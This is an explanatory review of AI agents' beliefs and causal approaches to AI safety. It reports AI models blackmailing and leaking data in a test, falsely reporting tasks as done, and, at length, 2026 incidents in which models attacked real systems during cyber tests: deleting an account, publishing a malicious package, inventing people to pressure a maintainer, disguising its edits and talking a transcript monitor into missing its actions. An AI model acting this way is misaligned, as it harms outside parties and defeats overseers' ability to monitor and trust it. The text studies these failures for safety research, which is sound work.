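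Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete a folder because they think it is backed up, but the backup has failed. The request is clear, but carrying it out would lose files the user thinks are safe. A good assistant has to infer what the user believes, compare this with what it can see, and warn them. *BASIS* (2026) tests agents on requests that rest on mistaken beliefs, a problem it describes as neglected. Most previous tests used vague or incomplete requests, where the agent could ask what the user meant.

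*Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites tests in which coding agents seldom asked for clarification of vague instructions and confidently went ahead. The judgement questions in SimpleToM suggest another practical problem, which is that an assistant may blame a customer for buying a product the customer couldn't have known was faulty. So models often have the knowledge they need to help, but don't reliably use it.

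The same ability could be used to manipulate people. Slater and colleagues give examples in which an agent chooses what somebody will see. In one, an assistant brings up the latest flight data so that a user realises a friend's plane will be late. In another, an agent that has done something wrong leaves evidence against a different agent where people will find it, and hides the rest of the evidence.

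The experiments described here show that a strong model can plan a sequence of actions to create a false belief, but they didn't test whether it can manipulate real people, who may be suspicious or check for themselves. Slater and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that every model was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. But the difference was only 8 percentage points for GPT-5, compared with almost 88 for Claude 3 Haiku, so it is unlikely to offer much protection as models improve.

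To find out whether a model is inclined to deceive or harm people, researchers have to test it in situations where nobody asks it to. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who gave models harmless business goals and access to email in an invented company, then put them under pressure from conflicting goals. Models from every developer tested sometimes behaved maliciously, for instance by blackmailing officials or leaking confidential information. The experiment shows that models can choose to do such things unasked, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Blackmail also differs from deception, because it depends on knowing what someone fears and doesn't require them to believe anything false.

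The book also describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers interacted with agents that had email, memory and access to files. Several times, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. These reports misled people, but they don't by themselves establish deception. An agent may have wrongly believed that the task was done, or it may write "done" at the end of every task, whatever the effect on the reader. To test for intent, researchers could repeat the task with an agent that has evidence of its failure, and vary whether a false report would gain it anything. If the false reports appeared only when they helped the agent get its work accepted, that would be much stronger evidence of deception than the reports alone.

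## The 2026 cybersecurity tests in which models acted on real systems

An agent also needs an accurate picture of its own situation, including whether its actions affect anyone outside a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026 that some of them had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. It then investigated why, and published the results that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

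### What the models were told and what they did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers use them to measure how dangerous a model's skills are, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block such work. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

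| Model | What it did | What it said about the systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered the site of a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and, in the worst run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, then entered a security firm's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
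| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, looked for others and broke into an unrelated system | A sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut itself off from its target, then entered an outside system and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

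Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model entered another company's systems during an outside firm's test, and Google said one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases as evidence that the problem affects several developers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an OpenAI case much like Opus 4.7's, in which models with accidental internet access broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company.

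The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a separate incident during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 involved Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

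### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the models behave as intended). The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they reached was simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems.

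The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It found no sign in these four incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

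The models' behaviour could have gone wrong at different points along a simple causal chain:

evidence → belief about the setting → action

Anthropic tested three explanations for the models' actions by editing what the models had seen, restarting them from that point and recording what they did next. If a model's false belief was reasonable, someone else with the same information should reach the same conclusion. If the model discounted the evidence, a fresh reader should interpret that evidence differently. If it cared too little about the consequences, changing its belief should make little difference to its actions.

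### Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission

When asked during the attack whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 correctly answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system, because it could reach the site from the exercise and the name matched.

Its actions depended on this second belief. In reruns, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a record of a business that had existed for years barely changed this (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

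The best explanation for this incident is that the model falsely believed it had permission. The belief had some basis, since nobody had told the model which systems were off limits. But it had been told it had no internet access, so reaching a real company should have made it suspicious. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that it had none. That is also evidence of too little concern, because the model could have considered that question before deleting anything.

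### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5's actions are much harder to explain as a reasonable mistake. When the repository's sign-up page tried to block automated users, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real and unacceptable attack, then decided the internet was probably simulated. One of its reasons was that the calendar showed 2026, which was the correct year. When security firms' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

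Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of it. This comparison exaggerates the model's bias, because the copies hadn't been told they were in a simulation, and a good simulation would produce much of the same evidence.

The change in the model's answers over time is more informative. Shortly after it had chosen its plan, about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the prompt hadn't changed and there were by then more signs that the internet was real. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27% against 13%). Tools that translate its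 internal activity into words sometimes suggested unspoken doubts, but their output can be fabricated, and Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive.

There is also good evidence that the model had too little concern for harm that was probable but not certain. Researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns, about as often as without the added signs. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published by that route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish.

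The behaviour was even more persistent when Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the AISI incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, such as that the maintainer was a real person. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that continuing was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the summary also told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. This resembles the gap between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them, but the consequences are much more serious.

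The position of a warning may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A clarification in a summary of earlier work may lose influence in the same way.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such tools too. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments. A lack of ability does not easily explain this, because it should produce mistakes in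 both directions.

### The models that looked for a way out

The internal research model had better grounds for its mistake, because its tests of whether the internet was real gave mixed results. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies seemed too fast. Even so, the model interpreted the evidence with a bias. It judged only 31% of the evidence to come from a real system, while fresh copies judged that 66% did.

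The model's actions did depend on what it believed. It always backed off when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the setting was real, and never when the statement said the setting was simulated. In the original run, it recognised a real company and stopped, but this was partly luck, because it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. Being unable to stop may therefore have contributed to its biased conclusions.

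The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit when it lost its target, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. It raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and it never questioned whether it had permission. This suggests too little concern, but Anthropic hasn't run the editing experiments on this incident, so the explanations are harder to tell apart.

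### When a small chance is enough

A model that is fairly sure it is in a simulation may still have good reason to stop. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 point, and publishing a harmful package does no damage in a simulation but 100 points of damage in the real world. These numbers are invented. If p is the probability that the repository is real, then

value of publishing = 1 − 100p

Stopping is worth 0, so publishing is better only if p is below 1%.

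Researchers stopped the transcript at an early point and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%, at which publishing is worth 1 − 5 = −4. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to "1 to 2% or less". Publishing is still worth −1 at 2%, and is no better than stopping at 1%. The model also argued that its next step, registering an account, wasn't the harmful one. That was a fair point, but it went on to publish the package without ever systematically testing whether the internet was real.

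Checking can be better than either publishing or stopping. If getting a reliable answer subtracts 0.1 points, at p = 5% checking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 points, because the model publishes only if the repository is simulated. Publishing without checking would be the best choice only if p were below about 0.1%.

The thresholds depend on how bad the harm is. If the damage were 10 points instead of 100, a 5% chance would not justify stopping. The calculation also assumes that harm and benefit can be measured on the same scale, which is one reason researchers have tried to define harm formally.

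### What a more accurate picture would have changed

Opus 4.7 would probably have avoided most of the damage it did if it had judged correctly whether it had permission. The internal research model would probably have left the real company alone if it had been certain the company was real. But when researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the company was real, it always started looking for another target that might be simulated, and it could have made the same mistake again. Mythos 5 carried on even when it said the target might be real, so a somewhat more accurate estimate would have changed little.

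A model's mistaken view that its environment is simulated can also mislead the people or programs supervising it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%.

Anthropic found no single cause in training. Many practice tasks use mock websites, so a model that assumes they aren't real is correct and can do as well as one that checks. This kind of ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralisation. Mythos 5's final training also left out a few exercises that reward a model for giving up on an impossible task, partly because Anthropic feared they would make the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8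 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

Better judgement would still not replace closing the connection. Anthropic believes that closing it would have prevented all four incidents. In the AISI test, the connection was deliberate, so the remaining protection was largely the caution of the people the model approached.

Newer models do better in simulated versions of these situations. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios in which a model might attack an unrelated party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its output correctly described the results as fabricated. The newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. They may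 have become more careful or merely better at recognising tests, and these scenarios can't show which.

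## Proposals to use causal models for safer systems

An AI system may behave well when it recognises a test and differently elsewhere, so good test results alone are a weak reason to trust it. Several research groups want to add safeguards built on causal models. These models describe how an agent's reward depends on its actions, how those actions affect people, or what the agent expects to happen. Most of the work so far consists of proofs and small simulations.

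### What an agent can gain by influencing

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity that the agent maximises. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find what an agent has an incentive to control. For a single decision, they prove that only variables on a path of this form can qualify:

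decision → variable → utility

Suppose a recommender decides which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The diagram contains these paths:

- original opinions → the recommender's estimate of them → posts
- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's later opinions → clicks

The user's original opinions also shape the later ones, but the recommender has no incentive to control the original opinions because it can't change the past. It may, however, get more clicks by changing the later opinions.

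In an invented example, a recommender shows a user 1,000 posts that suit their present tastes, and the user clicks on 30% of them, or 300 posts. If the recommender instead starts with 200 posts meant to make the user angry about one subject, the user clicks on only 20% of these, but then clicks on 50% of the remaining 800 posts, which are about that subject. This gives 40 + 400 = 440 clicks, so training on clicks favours making the user angry.

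The designers have to remove the path from posts to clicks that runs through later opinions, but keep the direct path, because good recommendations depend on it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes. In the example, that model would predict a click on 20% of the provocative posts throughout, or 200 clicks in all, so the recommender would get more reward by serving the user's existing tastes. This approach fails if the separate model learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed.

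The diagrams also show what an agent has an incentive to respond to. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, so the best predictor responds indirectly to race. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so the best predictor ignores it. Withholding the school from the predictor removes the incentive to respond to race. Designers would, however, want an agent to have an incentive to respond to an off switch.

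Later researchers have applied the same approach to other safety problems, including agents that tamper with their own reward, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). *MONA* (2025) applies it to agents that take many steps. Ordinary training by reward gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, so it may learn to set up a cheat that raises its reward ten steps later. Under MONA, each action receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of where the action seems to lead. The diagram then contains no path from the action to later rewards, but the action still affects the agent's reward through the overseer's approval, so the agent can gain by misleading the overseer.

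### Removing an incentive doesn't remove the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents to ignore whatever they could gain through a sensitive part of their surroundings. In a toy example, an agent gets 1 point for taking a long path to an ice cream and 10 for a short path, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short path after all. (Nothing in its objective gives it a reason to help them out.)

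Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' tastes drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Their tastes still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their tastes.

The main weakness of removing an agent's incentive to change something is that the agent may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and say that their method is safe only where accidental influence does little harm, which is hard to prove. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses past data to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, then directly penalises changes outside a range that the designers consider safe. This worked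 in simulation, but it depends on predicting people's reactions correctly.

Real platforms also contain causal paths that a designer may not think to include in a causal diagram. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign meant to do social good made a platform more engaging long after the campaign ended, because the recommender had learned from how people behaved during it. A diagram without an arrow from the campaign to the recommender's training data would omit this effect.

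Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and that it shows where an incentive can arise but not how strong it is. On the first limitation, they reply that many of the relationships follow from the designers' own choices. That is a good answer for the causal links into the reward, which the designers build themselves, but a much weaker one for the links that run through a user's mind.

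Language models can also draw causal diagrams themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), agents drew one before starting a task and updated it as they worked. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, GPT-4o refused 47% of the time, compared with 31% with an ordinary safety prompt and 18% with no safety prompt. On a separate set of phone tasks, success on harmless requests fell by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for consent before reading text messages. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less. Repeating the test with the arrows shuffled would show whether the gain came from the causal structure or mainly from the extra attention to consequences.

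### Comparing an outcome with what would have happened

Influence diagrams don't specify which effects are bad. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing how a person fares after an action with how they would have fared under a default action, such as no treatment.

In their main example, half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If both work equally well on patients who would have lived and patients who would have died, this is what happens to 100 patients:

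| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Eighty patients live in either case, so an agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer one treatment. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for expected harm:

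score = expected utility − λ × expected harm

The number λ is the extra weight given to harm. With λ = 1 and survival as the utility, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Penalising harm differs from ordinary caution, which penalises uncertainty. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that is certain to add $10, scale the investment up or down, or cancel it and give back her $80. An assistant that penalises uncertainty never makes the trade. Instead, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats market losses like losses it has caused. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

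Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose objective is based only on actual outcomes can't reliably avoid causing harm. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent do needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. Harm is needless if another action would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur.

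"Counterfactual Harm" tests its definition of harm on a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials. Compared with the dose that gave the greatest average improvement, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Like other counterfactuals, this kind of harm can't be measured directly in a trial. Trials of treatments 1 and 2 would give identical results, with 80% surviving on the treatment and 50% without it. Given only those figures, the share of all patients who die on the treatment but would have lived without it could be anything from 0% to 20%. A cautious agent could assume 20% for both treatments, but then it would rate them as equally harmful, and the definition would no longer help it choose between them.

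*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) also questions the ethics. Withholding a treatment from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save, but a harm penalty gives the first more weight. This can lead to more deaths. Suppose a third treatment cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. Its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so with λ = 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775. The agent would choose treatment 1, which scores 0.8, and five more patients in every hundred would die. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls basing treatment decisions on such counterfactuals "dangerously misguided". By contrast, according to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Mueller and Pearl interpret "first do no harm" as a reason to give harm more weight than benefit.

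Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add a puzzle about comparing more than two options. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects) and invent these results:

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

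At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm more patients than they help compared with no treatment.

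Richens and colleagues' score avoids this circle if the default stays fixed, because each option then gets a single number. But the choice of default then matters more, and someone has to justify it.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) proposes using the rate of harm alongside average effects. This is easiest to defend when the rate of harm only breaks ties between treatments with the same average result. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2 causes no extra deaths on average, but choosing it over the third treatment does. Breaking ties this way still requires some evidence about who would have lived otherwise, such as knowledge of how each treatment causes deaths.

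### Predicting an agent from its model of the world

If testers could read an agent's causal model, they could learn about its choices in a dangerous situation without putting it in one. They could set a variable in the model, see which action the agent would rate highest, and check what it expected that action to do to people. In the cybersecurity tests, for example, they could have checked whether Mythos 5 expected its package to reach real computers. Current tools can't read an agent's beliefs reliably enough to do this, so testers mostly rely on behaviour.

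In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict about an agent from its behaviour. They generously assume that the agent always chooses the best action according to its own causal model, that this model correctly predicts the results of every action in familiar conditions, and that the observer sees the agent's choices, their outcomes and its rewards. The observer has seen the agent in only one set of conditions, or a few, whereas the earlier proofs required observing an agent through a huge range of changes to recover its causal model.

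In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In familiar conditions it knows these results:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Abnormal | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure normal. The patients whose pressure used to be abnormal may differ in other ways, and nobody has seen how they respond once it is normal, so B may not be the better treatment, even though it looks like the obvious choice. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the data. In one, 80% of patients on the drug would recover if given B and 20% if given A. In the other, 40% would recover if given B and 80% if given A. The AI could have learned either model, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

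Among the 40% with normal pressure, B adds 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the overall recovery rate. Among the other 60%, the AI might at the extremes predict that B cures everyone and A nobody, or the reverse, which adds or subtracts 0.6. B's predicted advantage over A therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

If 90% of patients originally had normal pressure, the known part would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the unknown part would be between −0.1 and 0.1. The advantage would then lie between 0.35 and 0.55, so the AI would have to choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact, meaning that whenever it can't rule out a choice, some model that fits the observed behaviour would lead the agent to make that choice. Watching the agent in more conditions can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the test can't rule out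 any choice.

The agent's goal may also differ from its recorded reward, as it did in CoinRun. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good, the range in the main example widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If there is no known link between the AI's notion of health and the recorded outcome, past behaviour provides no information about the choice. Behaviour also cannot show whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

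Real systems are less consistent than this ideal agent. Added evidence made Mythos 5 write far more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Bellot and colleagues can allow for small errors in an agent's model and for an agent that ignores small differences between options, but not for one whose beliefs hardly affect its actions. This doesn't weaken their negative result, because an inconsistent agent is presumably even harder to predict. But reading out an agent's model would be less useful unless testers also showed that the model guides the agent's actions.

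### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to avoid the problem of inferring an AI system's goals by building systems that have none. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a Scientist AI that would explain and predict without choosing actions in the world. People could use it to check the proposals of other AI systems, or to research how to build more capable AI safely.

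A language model that learns to imitate text will reproduce common falsehoods along with the truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore rewrites each claim in the training data as a report that a particular source made it. The claim's truth becomes a separate, hidden variable, and training pushes the system towards the probability that the evidence justifies.

For example, a claim might have a 10% chance of being true before we know what a website says about it. The website would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The chance that the website makes the claim is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63%. If it does, the chance that the claim is true is 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%. An imitator needs only the 63% figure, but someone deciding whether to believe the claim needs the 14% figure.

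Predictions can also change what they predict. If an influential system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore gain by choosing forecasts that make themselves come true. In an influence diagram, this is the path forecast → customers → accuracy. Scientist AI removes this path by keeping the consequences of published forecasts out of training. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that the predictor also treats its own published output as an intervention, not as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues made the same correction for imitators that treated their own choices as if an expert had made them.

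Progress in 2026 was mainly theoretical. In July, the nonprofit LawZero announced a formal safety case for the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Bengio had launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it was still building the system in November 2026.

One objection is that people want AI to do things, and a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could use it to find which of 1,000 actions would most probably achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. In LawZero's design, a separate component called the Scaffold decides which outputs to release, so it is responsible for much of the system's safety. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* notes that the Scaffold's rules should be written in advance and open to audit. This is a reasonable answer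 for an organisation that runs the whole system, but it doesn't stop someone who obtains the predictor from writing a different program around it.

### Guarantees and the open world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes requiring a quantitative safety guarantee before an AI system is used. The guarantee needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

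Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a person, and its sensors detect people at 3 metres. It takes half a second to react and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. At a speed *v*, it needs

0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 2)

metres to stop. At 2 metres per second that is 1 + 1 = 2 metres, so the robot passes. If a wet floor reduces its braking to 0.8, it needs 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 metres and hits the person. The calculation was correct, but the world model left out water. A cautious designer would assume the weaker braking throughout and limit the robot to about 1.8 metres per second.

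Critics object that nobody can write down or verify a causal model of the open world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model needs only the detail that matters for the safety rule and the place of use, and that it should overestimate the danger where possible. This reply is convincing for a warehouse with a controlled floor, but much less so for an agent with a web browser, because its actions could affect almost anyone.

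Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how such a guarantee could fail. A verifier could easily have proved that the AI models posed no danger to outsiders if its world model assumed that the test machines had no internet connection. The proof would have been valid but its conclusion false, because the machines were connected. Avoiding this error required someone to check whether the connection was closed, but not to model the whole internet. A guarantee is therefore most useful when it rests on a few assumptions that people can test and keep monitoring.

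Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, doubts that current learned world models can fill the gap. A driving model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but safety engineers need to know what will happen to *this* car when its visibility falls, and at what point the assumptions behind its approval stop holding. Most current world models don't represent those assumptions, so a model could predict traffic very well and still be of little use in a safety case.

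### Better causal models can also serve harmful goals

An agent that understands causes better will usually plan better, even if its goal is to commit fraud or hide evidence. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper by Song and Cai for a 2027 conference, studies agents that coordinate several tools, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. Song and Cai prove that a model trained only on recordings keeps making errors about the agent's own actions when a hidden cause affects both the actions and the results. These errors can spread from one tool to the next. Giving agents a causal model improved their planning, most clearly in tasks with structured tools.

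The usual reply is that an agent also needs causal knowledge to avoid harm, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues supports this. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent with such knowledge will use it to avoid harm. GPT-5 needed to understand what Olivia would see to deceive her about the laptop, and it could have used the same understanding to keep her informed.

How serious the concern is depends on who has the causal model. With influence diagrams and model-based guarantees, the designers can keep the model, and the system need not learn anything new. A harm penalty requires the agent to have the model, so it makes sense only if the penalty reliably controls what the agent does. Scientist AI would concentrate causal knowledge in a system without goals, but the people asking it questions would have goals. An honest answer to "which change to this software would go unnoticed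 longest?" could help an attacker as much as it helps the software's defenders.
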